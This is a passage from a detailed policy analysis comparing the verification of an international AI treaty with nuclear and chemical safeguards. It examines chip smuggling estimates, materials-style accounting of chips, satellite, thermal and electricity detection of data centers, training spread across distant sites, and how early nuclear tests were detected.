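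For now, a state could misuse a declared data center with less risk of exposure than a declared enrichment plant. IAEA inspectors already have the right to enter enrichment plants, check nuclear material accounts and take swabs, while AI inspectors would depend on a promising classifier and several devices that have not yet been built. A data center is more comparable to a pesticide plant, since chemical inspectors also see only part of a plant's activity and cannot prevent a later switch to weapons. But they can test for a banned substance during a visit, and nobody can yet do the equivalent for a large cluster whose owner is trying to deceive inspectors.

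## Whether AI chips can be tracked like fissile material

Inspectors can check what a data center is computing only if they know that it exists and holds AI chips. Nuclear inspectors can keep accounts of fissile material, but Horowitz and Kahn doubt that governments can control any AI input in this way. Chips are the obvious input to try. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most advanced ones out of China, and the results are the best evidence so far of how well anyone can track a chip after it leaves the factory.

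### Chips, plutonium and precursors

| | Fissile material | Chemical precursors | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | More than a dozen states have made some | Thousands of chemical plants | A few designers and factories |
| Substitutes | None | Often another precursor | Other makes of AI chip, but hardly anything else |
| Useful life | Thousands of years or more | Often years, in good storage | Several years of heavy use |
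| Means of tracing | Isotope measurements, plant accounts | Purchase records, plant accounts | Serial numbers, sales records |
| Detection at a distance | Radiation over a few meters; gas from reprocessing over much more | Very little | No radiation; heat and power use once running |

Chips compare best with fissile material on the number of producers, and fairly well on how hard they are to replace. AI developers can switch among chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so a treaty would have to cover all of them, but developers would struggle to do without AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run on scattered computers has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. No government could secretly use ordinary phones and computers instead, because training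 one frontier model would take 5–10% of all those in the world, according to an estimate cited in the same post.

Chips also have a much shorter life than fissile material. Plutonium-239, the isotope that matters most for bombs, takes about 24,000 years to lose half its quantity, so a hidden stock remains a threat indefinitely. AI chips wear out, and newer ones overtake them. Suppose, with an invented rate, that a tenth of a hidden stock fails each year. After five years, 100,000 chips would have fallen to

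100,000 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 59,000.

If inspectors could keep new chips out of a covert program, the problem would gradually shrink, but a program that needed only a year or two would finish first.

Chips emit no radiation, but this matters less than it may seem because fissile material is also hard to detect from a distance. A detector at a gate can pick up plutonium over a few meters, but shielding weakens the signal, and highly enriched uranium emits much less radiation. No outside instrument detected Syria's hidden uranium metal. Radiation and particle traces are most useful to inspectors already inside the building. Chips leave no similar traces, and outsiders may learn little about a program's hardware by examining its finished model. From a distance, a crate of idle chips is about as hard to find as a shielded plutonium core, but chips need electricity and cooling once they are put to use.

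### From lithography machine to server rack

The supply chain for AI chips starts with a few companies and ends with many buyers. ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Nvidia designs chips but has no factory, so TSMC makes them, printing, etching and coating the wafers many times over several months before cutting them into processors. A packaging plant, often also TSMC's, joins each processor to several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only three firms make. Server makers such as Supermicro and Dell mount the packaged chips in servers, which they sell to cloud companies, laboratories, universities and resellers around the world.

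Because each step needs parts from the one before, inspectors could compare the totals from different steps. Suppose each chip needs five stacks of memory, and the three memory firms sold 10 million stacks for AI chips in a year. The packaging plants could then have finished at most 2 million chips. If the plants declared only 1.9 million, inspectors would ask where the other 500,000 stacks had gone. Nuclear accountants do something similar when they compare a reactor's operating history with the plutonium in its spent fuel.

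Tracking is harder near the end of the supply chain, where there are many more sellers and buyers. In the main cases collected in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the hardware was diverted after it left the chip factory, through cloud companies, brokers and employees of a server maker.

The United States and its allies can also monitor only the part of the supply chain they control. In China, Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC manufactures them. By April 2026, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That ranking uses the chips' rated speeds, which may overstate Huawei's computing power, and it partly reflects a pause in Nvidia's official exports. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a draft plan for a network of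 data centers in which 80% of the chips would be Chinese. The target date is 2028, but Chinese factories may not be able to make enough chips by then.

Domestic chip production weakens foreign control, as Iran's own centrifuges did. Exporters cannot withhold chips that a country makes itself, and no American company has records of where Huawei's chips went. A treaty could restore some of that knowledge by placing inspectors in SMIC's factories, but China would have to agree. For now, Chinese chips also put anyone hiding them at a disadvantage. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, report that Huawei trails Nvidia in performance and energy efficiency, so a covert program that relied on Huawei would need more chips and more electricity for the same work.

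### How many chips went astray

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department tightened the rules a year later, and in April 2025 began requiring licenses for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits.

Estimates of chip smuggling rose quickly. In one of the first, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a Washington think tank, expected that hundreds of chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China illegally that year. CNAS (2025) put the figure for 2024 at about 140,000, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Smuggling surely grew in between, but part of the increase in the estimates may only be because reporters and prosecutors had started looking for it.

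In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s to China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence range), with a median of 660,000. The median would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

Epoch AI estimated the number of diverted chips from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it listed the cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone missing or gone to China. These cases involved about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and chips that might never have arrived, then scaled it up for unnoticed cases. Its median guess was that about a quarter of diversion comes to light, but the rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, and Epoch AI chose it partly by looking at tax evasion and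 corporate fraud. This method gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold. Journalists' reports suggested between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then added about a fifth for buyers who arranged their own imports, and got a median of about 700,000 chips.

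The two medians are close, which is mildly reassuring, but the estimates are not fully independent because some of the same chips are probably counted in both. The top of each method's range is also about ten times the bottom. Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging the two made its final range narrower.

Two cases supply about nine-tenths of the export list. The first involves Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse several people there of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth that arrived, although other passages imply that at least half of the $2.5 billion did. The second case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, and its count is in dispute.

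### Megaspeed's 50,000 chips

*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. It installed servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Chinese companies, which American rules generally allow. In late 2025 the US government asked Nvidia to check that the chips were where they should be. Nvidia found about 86,000 but could not find the other 50,000.

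Nvidia later said that it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not said how many it found there. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, said that the company had "counted every one". Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips. But two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told journalists that they did not have Megaspeed's servers, and American officials still suspect that some of the chips went to China.

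Outsiders cannot settle this from what Nvidia has published. It is quite possible for a second count to find 50,000 chips in warehouses, since companies do store hardware before installing it. However, Nvidia was auditing one of its largest customers in the region, and in November 2026 it opened an investigation into Huang, who had admitted to an affair with a senior Megaspeed executive. A treaty inspector would have had to publish a list of serial numbers and locations, or at least show one to the other side.

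The missing chips were mostly Blackwells, a newer and faster Nvidia generation, so Epoch AI counts them as about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Without them, its total for known cases would fall from 282,000 to 171,000. Its final estimate would fall by less, because the model already allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips reached China. Other evidence has since suggested a higher number. Grunewald relays a claim by two people who know a former Megaspeed executive that the executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips through Chinese companies. If true, that would be about half the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate, though some may be the same ones Megaspeed bought.

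Researchers working only from public records find much less. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, reports what it found:

- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 of the chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.
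- Traders diverted 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- Megaspeed's ownership is opaque, and some of its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

At the roughly $30,000 a chip that the universities paid, the 50 shipments would have contained about 450 chips. The two sets of records therefore cover roughly 500 chips, or about one in every thousand that Epoch AI thinks reached China. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the trade, which is easy to believe. They still matter because each of these chips is tied to a document, while nobody has identified most of the chips in Epoch AI's much larger total.

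Some evidence has also emerged inside China. A Reuters review described in AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) identified more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects built around restricted Nvidia processors. If developers spent all of that on chips at the prices in the Supermicro case, they could buy around 100,000. Two weeks later, *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) reported on banned equipment at a Chinese data center. Companies leave records of tenders, loans and leases even when the hardware is contraband, though a state program could avoid some of that paperwork.

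Developers can also use foreign chips without smuggling them. Unlike plutonium, chips can be used remotely, so a developer in Beijing can train a model on chips in Malaysia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian account of reporting by the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign computing at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Both figures exceed Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips. Knowing where every chip is would not reveal who was using it, so a treaty would need records of customers as well as hardware.

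### Smugglers and treaty cheats

Export controls so far give little reason to expect that AI chips can be tracked as closely as plutonium. No state is known to have diverted even one significant quantity of plutonium from a declared facility under comprehensive safeguards. By contrast, hundreds of thousands of AI chips probably reached China within about three years despite US export controls.

But the comparison is unfair because it sets inspections that states have agreed to against export controls. The IAEA has inspectors, cameras and seals at the facilities it safeguards, and the state concerned has promised to cooperate. American export controls bind sellers but give nobody the right to enter a Chinese data center and count the chips, and selling a restricted chip inside China is not a crime. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that inspectors with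 access could immediately start on the much simpler job of counting the chips at each declared site and installing security cameras to make sure that none leave. The United Nations brief adds that manufacturers could build controls into the hardware.

The failure was also only partial. With no access, outsiders used court papers and journalism to produce an estimate whose upper bound is about five and a half times its lower bound. That is imprecise by the standards of plutonium accounting, but the gap between the bounds is only about 6 or 7% of the world's stock of AI chips. Foreign governments had no comparable estimate for Iraq's enrichment program in 1990.

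Power needs can also expose an implausible order. Grunewald points out that the servers in the Supermicro case reportedly went to a firm in Bangkok, where they would have needed over 100 megawatts of data center capacity. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total. Anyone comparing the two numbers would have questioned the order, but the servers had already shipped.

A more worrying difference is that the known smugglers mostly sought profit. CNAS observed in 2023 that independent entrepreneurs seemed to run more of the trade than state-backed networks did. Dealers have to advertise, which is how reporters counted them. A government that wanted chips for a covert program would not need to advertise, and it could also fail to declare chips that its companies already own. The smuggling estimates are little help in judging how many chips a state could hold back this way. The National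 Academies likewise found existing plutonium stocks easier to hide than new production.

On balance, the record shows that export controls do not track chips well enough for a treaty and that inspections would do considerably better. Nobody has tried them, so any estimate of how much better is a guess.

### One percent of 8 tonnes, one percent of 20 million

Nuclear accounting works like a bank statement. Inspectors take the material that a plant had at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the answer with what is there at the end:

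unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock).

If no one diverted any plutonium and the instruments were perfect, the result would be zero. Real instruments have errors, and some plutonium sticks to pipes and filters. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% error there would be 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities.

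The amount that inspectors could reliably catch is larger still. Suppose that the 80 kg is one standard deviation, that the errors follow a normal distribution, and that inspectors will tolerate a false alarm in 5% of honest years. They would then raise the alarm only when more than 1.645 × 80 ≈ 132 kg was missing. To be 95% sure of setting it off, a cheat would have to take

(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 ≈ 263 kg,

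or enough for more than thirty bombs. This is why the IAEA does not rely on a single yearly balance at large plants, and adds more frequent measurements, cameras and seals.

Epoch AI estimates that Google holds AI chips equivalent to about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total, which implies a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents. If a count missed 1% of that stock, the missing 200,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a day and a half at 40% of their rated speed.

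The required accuracy is similar for chips and fissile material. One significant quantity is 0.1% of what the plutonium plant handles in a year. Koopmanschap and Barten think sites become much harder to find below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is 0.05% of the world's stock. Under the MIRI draft, however, inspectors would have to worry about any unmonitored cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which is less than a millionth of the stock. No accounting system could be that accurate, so such a strict limit would have to rely mainly on deterrence and on the difficulty of doing anything dangerous with so few chips.

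Chip accounts and plutonium accounts contain different kinds of error. Plutonium in a tank of acid can only be measured approximately, and nobody can tell which grams are missing. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so an inspector in front of a rack can count them exactly. Errors in chip accounts arise because somebody has sold, moved or failed to report chips. A gap can therefore lead back to a particular buyer, as it did with Megaspeed, and investigators can then look for the chips. But better instruments will not reduce the error if the missing chips were never on the list.

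Outside estimates of chip stocks are not yet accurate to anywhere near 1%. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own chips are equivalent to between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100s. That 1.4 million range is about twice the median estimate for all smuggling to China, even though Google is a public company that is not hiding anything. Google presumably knows the real number to within a small fraction of a percent. A treaty could remove most of this uncertainty for declared owners by requiring them to disclose their records.

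Counting chips would not be enough, because the same chips can do permitted or forbidden work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every hour of chip time and what they used it for, so that outsiders could check how much went into making models more capable. They argue that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. At a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is the full-time work of 60,000. Lost plutonium may turn up later, but inspectors can't recover a past hour of computing, so they have to catch a false entry from the records and from whatever the chips produced.

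### What the 98.5% estimate covers

The AI Futures Project gives the most optimistic estimate for locating chips, that 98.5% of existing ones would be found under its Plan A, a detailed scenario for an agreement between the United States and China in the late 2020s. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who wrote some of the plan, describes the process. The two governments first take joint control of new chips by telling the few designers and factories to supply only licensed customers and sending auditors to check. They then look for existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and investigators trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The located chips would then move to sites that each side could audit.

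Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5% first to all existing chips and later to China's chips alone, when it says that the United States could be confident of having at least that share of them under audit. With the stocks of late 2025, the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents on the first reading. On the second it would be about 30,000, since China had roughly 2 million if Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is right. Both numbers would be larger by the late 2020s as stocks grow.

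Either way, this is a forecast about a treaty that does not exist, under which both governments open their records. It also looks hard to achieve given the smuggling estimates. If 660,000 of China's 2 million H100-equivalents arrived illegally, then for the forecast to hold, investigators could miss only 30,000 of them, even if they found every other chip in the country. They would have to find about 95% of the chips that could not be tracked through sales records. They could do that if most of those chips now sit in large data centers, or if the Chinese government hands over its own companies' records, which it would be least likely to do for chips it meant to keep.

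The day after the plan's release, Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A*, a list of research still to do, that members of the forecasting team had disagreed about covert projects while drafting the plan, and that they "continue to have substantial uncertainty".

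## Buildings, heat and electricity

Once someone installs missing AI chips and turns them on, a satellite or a power company might detect the building, its electricity supply or its waste heat. A data center doing forbidden work looks like a lawful one, which some people cite as a reason AI is harder to expose, but the same is true of enrichment plants. If nobody has declared the site, searchers must first distinguish a data center from a warehouse, which is harder for smaller sites.

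### What a satellite can see

From above, data centers and warehouses both look like big boxes with flat, pale roofs. Analysts tell them apart by the equipment outside, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes how the research group tracks AI data centers. A modern data center has cooling units on its roof or along its walls, which look like rows of boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in lines beside the building, and a nearby substation connects the site to the grid. A warehouse has loading bays and trucks instead.

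In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an image analyst tested how much ordinary optical satellites could show about two large sites. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna was building 20 data halls of 5 megawatts each. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free image from the day before showed disturbed earth inside a new perimeter. The following April, the company announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was still nearing completion in August, about four months after the announcement.

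The other site was Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI was already running about 200,000 AI chips. The analyst identified three substations, two kinds of cooling equipment and a group of gas turbines. The local utility had published the capacity of one large substation, 150 megawatts. Another looked about the same size, so the analyst inferred that it had a similar capacity, which the utility's announcements roughly confirmed. A new data center does not always need a new building. xAI put Colossus in a disused appliance factory, and the visible changes were in the power and cooling equipment around it.

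Aerial photographs exposed a breach of the rules at Colossus. By April 2025, photographs from a chartered plane had shown 35 turbines, though the authorities had offered xAI permits for only 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after the public complained. But the photographers already knew where Colossus was. The Federation of American Scientists considers optical images good for following construction but poor for finding data centers from scratch. Even very large data centers vary so much, and can look so generic, that an analyst might not recognize one without a tip.

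Epoch AI's analysts also usually start from a lead, which they get from company announcements, news reports or other people's databases, then turn to satellite images and permits for detail. For example, they read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. The American analysts who found Natanz probably had some idea of what to look for as well. People can search a county by eye, but they would need software that detects data centers automatically to search a country the size of China, and such software is still mostly an idea.

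Satellites can best observe a data center during construction. Clearing land, pouring foundations and raising steel change a large area over many months, and an image of the open foundations may show where the rows of chips will stand. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Once the roof is on, satellite images show only the outside. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) expect that more unusual sites would also be easiest to spot by satellite during construction, as well as during maintenance.

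### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses becomes heat, so the cooling equipment outside a data center indicates how much computing it can support. Epoch AI uses it to estimate IT power, meaning the electricity that the servers and network equipment draw:

IT power = (cooling capacity of each unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. A cooling unit's capacity depends on its type and on the number and size of its fans. The group worked out this relationship from the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, its analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

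Other estimates are rougher. In principle the method could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI could compare its results with another estimate of IT power, they were between 77% and 118% of that estimate, but it had already adjusted the model using the same data. It expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it put at 130 megawatts would probably use between 93 and 182. That range is wide for anyone counting a rival's chips, but a site at either end is far too big to ignore. For Colossus, the estimate based on cooling equipment was 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

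Bigger mistakes happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once calculated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin because its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data center buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as developers pack more power into the same space.

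Some satellites can measure heat directly. Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, examined images of a uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. The plant used gaseous diffusion, an older method that needs much more power than centrifuges. Each of its three main buildings covered more than 11 hectares, and Bernstein calculated that their roofs would typically be 10 to 15 °C warmer than the surrounding air. The plant stood out in the images, even though each pixel covered a square 120 meters across. But wind could cool the roofs by about as much as the plant warmed them, and a government could try to conceal the heat. Bernstein therefore recommended using thermal images to prompt inspections rather than replace them.

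Thermal cameras have since improved. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can produce images with pixels 3.5 meters across, each covering less than a thousandth of the area of one of Bernstein's. The Federation of American Scientists thinks such images could show heat from a data center's roofs, chillers and substations, but leaves testing this to future research.

### How big each facility has to be

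An H100 chip and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so a site with 200,000 of these chips needs about 260 megawatts before cooling. On a similar basis, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site operating in September 2026, needed 946 megawatts.

A plant that enriches uranium for one bomb a year uses hardly any power by comparison. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, considered a plant with 1,000 centrifuges of a Pakistani design. It could make 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year, slightly less than one significant quantity, in about 500 square meters and using about 200 kilowatts. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every state could build basic centrifuges and that a secret program using them would be "enormously difficult" to detect. Kemp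 also writes, in a passage quoted by Milan (2025) in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, that a one-bomb-a-year plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator.

A data center with 100,000 H100s draws about 650 times as much power as Habib's centrifuge plant, and Colossus 2 draws nearly 5,000 times as much. The heat is also more concentrated. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (Physics Today, 2008) put a typical centrifuge plant at about 160 watts per square meter, which is similar to a restaurant and too little to show up in infrared images. Khazna's plan for Ajman, 100 megawatts on 100,000 square meters, comes to about 1,000 watts per square meter.

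Centrifuge plants have other signatures, but they are weak. Habib calculated that searchers could pick up the magnetic field of the motors from at most 3 kilometers away, and often only from much closer. Little uranium escapes into the air, because most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure. Kemp therefore suggested in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols Produced by UF6* (2008) looking for the plants that convert uranium into gas for the centrifuges, since those plants may be easier to detect. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016) found that nobody had yet deployed a robust system for detecting secret nuclear programs from traces in the environment.

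Plutonium production is easier to see. Kemp explains in MIT News' *Explained* that reactors produce a lot of heat, which infrared satellites can search for, and that they leak small amounts of radioactive gas. A reactor running on natural uranium makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. To make 8 kg, one significant quantity, in a year of continuous running, it would need an output of about

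8,000 ÷ (0.9 × 365) ≈ 24 megawatts.

A data center with about 18,000 H100s would give off as much heat.

Nerve agent plants vary too much in size and power use for a single figure to describe them, but they can be small. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin in a three-story building at a rural compound. A plant like this needs electricity for pumps, refrigeration and ventilation, but probably no more than a few megawatts. Neighbors complained of foul smells in 1994, and police found a by-product of sarin in the soil. Those leaks were much better evidence than the building's size or power use.

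| Facility | Approximate size | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge plant, one bomb's worth of uranium a year | 500 square meters | 0.2 megawatts of electricity |
| Nerve agent plant | An ordinary industrial building | Probably a few megawatts of electricity at most |
| Reactor, one bomb's worth of plutonium a year | A reactor hall and cooling equipment | 24 megawatts of heat |
| Data center with 100,000 H100s | Tens of thousands of square meters or more | 130 megawatts of electricity |
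| Data center with 200,000 H100s | Tens of thousands of square meters or more | 260 megawatts of electricity |
| Colossus 2, September 2026 | Tens of thousands of square meters or more | 946 megawatts of electricity |

At frontier scale, AI facilities are distinctive, much more so than a small centrifuge plant. A centrifuge plant's low power use does not guarantee secrecy, though, since American intelligence found both Natanz and Fordow before either had enriched any uranium.

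The table is a little unfair, because it sets the smallest useful enrichment plant beside some of the largest AI sites. A data center that drew only 200 kilowatts, like Habib's centrifuge plant, could run about 150 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, they would need

10²⁴ ÷ (150 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁷ seconds,

or a little over six months, to complete a training run of the size that the MIRI draft bans. They would need more than five years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale of the leading models of 2024. So under a very strict treaty, a serious violation could fit in a building as inconspicuous as a centrifuge plant. If the treaty's concern was frontier-scale training, a violation would need a much bigger site.

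Uranium enrichment was once as conspicuous as frontier AI is now. Bernstein describes diffusion plants as among the largest roofed buildings in the world, but centrifuges removed most of that signature. Frontier AI could also become less conspicuous if developers needed far fewer chips.

### Electricity records

Iraq's enrichment plant at Tarmiya used so much electricity that inspectors doubted the cover story, but they noticed this only when they gained access after a war. Outsiders without access would learn little from national statistics. China uses more than 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of over 1.1 million megawatts, and a 130-megawatt data center would be about one part in 9,000 of that. Even a site the size of Colossus 2 would add less than 0.1%, which could easily go unnoticed amid the extra demand of a hot summer.

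Local records are much more revealing, because a new 130-megawatt customer is a major addition for the company that has to supply it. In the United States, much of this information is public. The Memphis utility published a satellite image with two of the Colossus substations marked, and developers usually need an air quality permit that lists the number of backup generators and the capacity of each. A government running a covert program could keep such records secret. Foreign intelligence services would then have to steal them, or a treaty would have to require utilities to hand them over so that inspectors could look for large loads that no declared site explained.

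Even without records, analysts can look for new power lines and substations. Substations are harder to spot in China, where they are often inside ordinary-looking buildings. Some in the Emirates are too, and the heat there is a good reason to put them indoors.

These methods also work less well on smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites may miss a data center with fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, a size that corresponds to roughly 10 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is probably too little to reveal them. That is still 30 times as much as the small centrifuge plant uses, so electricity records would be even less help in finding the plant.

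### Seen but not recognized

Large data centers are common, and most were not built for AI. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate from 2023 that about 500 data centers worldwide had a capacity of more than 10 megawatts, and companies have built many more since. As of 2024, AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centers' electricity use. Analysts could therefore see a covert AI site in satellite images every week and not distinguish it from other data centers.

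A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring states to declare all their large data centers. Analysts would compare the list with satellite images and ask about any missing site, and a few hundred sites would be manageable to check. But some data centers run a government's classified networks, and the government might refuse to let foreign inspectors into those sites even if they held no AI chips. A refusal would therefore prove little, which could help a covert program. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for the buildings that hold them.

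Public trackers still cover only part of the world's AI infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced a database of 13 large American sites. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten, using older data, had estimated that it covered 15% of the world's AI chips.

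The 46% does not measure the chance of finding a covert site, because the owners of the sites in the database were not hiding them, and many had issued press releases. Most of the missing 54% is probably not hidden either, since the group has concentrated on the biggest sites and on those that opened in 2024 or later. It warns that many data centers under 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power.

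Coverage of AI data centers is worst in China, where an American search for a covert program would matter most. An older dataset, described in Epoch AI's *Coverage*, included 10% to 20% of the world's AI clusters by computing power in early 2025, but only about 2% of the chips that Nvidia had designed for sale in China. Epoch AI called its coverage of Chinese companies "particularly poor", and its newer database still consists mostly of American sites. Cottier and Bye's study of Huawei's Horinger data center shows that outsiders can examine a Chinese site once they know about it, but they learn of fewer sites without permits and local news to provide leads. Chinese analysts can find American sites much more easily because they can read the permits online.

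American intelligence agencies can presumably see far more of China than Epoch AI can, since they have better satellites and can also use spies and intercepted communications. The size of their advantage is secret, so the public figures are best read as a minimum.

### Training across distant sites

A state could also divide its chips among many sites, each too small for satellites to find reliably. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each instead of one with 100,000. They think a state determined to cheat could easily afford this even if it made training 30% more expensive.

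The main obstacle to splitting a training run across sites is the connection between them, because the chips have to keep exchanging updates. *Agora* (2026) explains that large training runs normally depend on very fast links, identical chips, and reliable hardware owned by one operator. Links between distant sites are much slower, and the survey *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes them as the bottleneck. If the sites exchanged everything at every step, the chips would be idle much of the time. Researchers have therefore developed methods that let each site work alone for longer and send smaller updates.

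Google trained early versions of its Gemini model across several data centers, so it was possible to train a frontier model of that time this way. But Google used big clusters and its own fast network, and splitting a training run among a few large data centers would do little to hide it.

Training across scattered sites with slower links would help a cheat more, but the published results are for smaller models. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that performed as well as one trained in one place with similar data and computing power. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a public training run at 7.5 billion parameters and suggests that the field may be further ahead than many researchers realize. The survey reports a method that works for models of up to 100 billion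 parameters. Even so, *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) attributes recent progress almost entirely to a few companies with vast, centralized computing centers.

No frontier model is publicly known to have been trained across dozens of small sites. This is only weak evidence that it can't be done, because companies with no need to hide have little reason to accept the extra cost and trouble.

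Dispersal also gives searchers more places to find. Twenty sites mean twenty power connections, twenty sets of deliveries and a lot more staff. Suppose that searchers had only a 10% chance of noticing each site, and that these chances were independent. They would then have a

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

chance of noticing at least one. The real figure would be lower, because a disguise that works at one site will probably work at the next. Finding one site would not immediately reveal the other nineteen or show that they were working together, but investigators could follow its suppliers, network links and employees.

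*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite and infrared images as a supplement to stronger methods, partly because AI training is becoming easier to spread out. It also notes that hiding a data center is likely to raise its cost and involve more people who might talk. Whistleblowers and records tracking each chip from the factory could still expose a program that splits its chips among many small sites.

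## What replaces the test explosion

Searchers who miss a covert program's buildings might still notice its results. A nuclear test shakes the ground and may release radioactive particles, so other countries can usually tell that the bomb worked. AI development has no similar signal, which is why Iskander Rehman thinks it lacks "threshold observability". This difference is smaller than it looks, because some states have built nuclear weapons without testing them, and a test exposes a program only after it has built a bomb.

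### Filter paper over the Pacific

After the Second World War, the US Air Force fitted filter-paper scoops to three squadrons of B-29 weather planes, whose routes included Japan, Alaska and the North Pole (Physics Today, 1996). On 3 September 1949, one of the planes landed in Alaska after a routine flight from Japan, and technicians found radioactive traces on its filters. The discovery was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111 (Burr, 2009).

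Given that record, American scientists wanted much more evidence. Further flights collected more samples, British planes sampled the same air mass as it passed north of Scotland, and the US Navy analyzed rainwater. Chemists identified fission products, the fragments left when uranium or plutonium atoms split, and judged them at most about a month old. Weather analysts traced the winds back and dated the explosion to between 27 and 29 August. The Soviet Union had tested a plutonium bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August. President Truman announced the discovery 25 days later.

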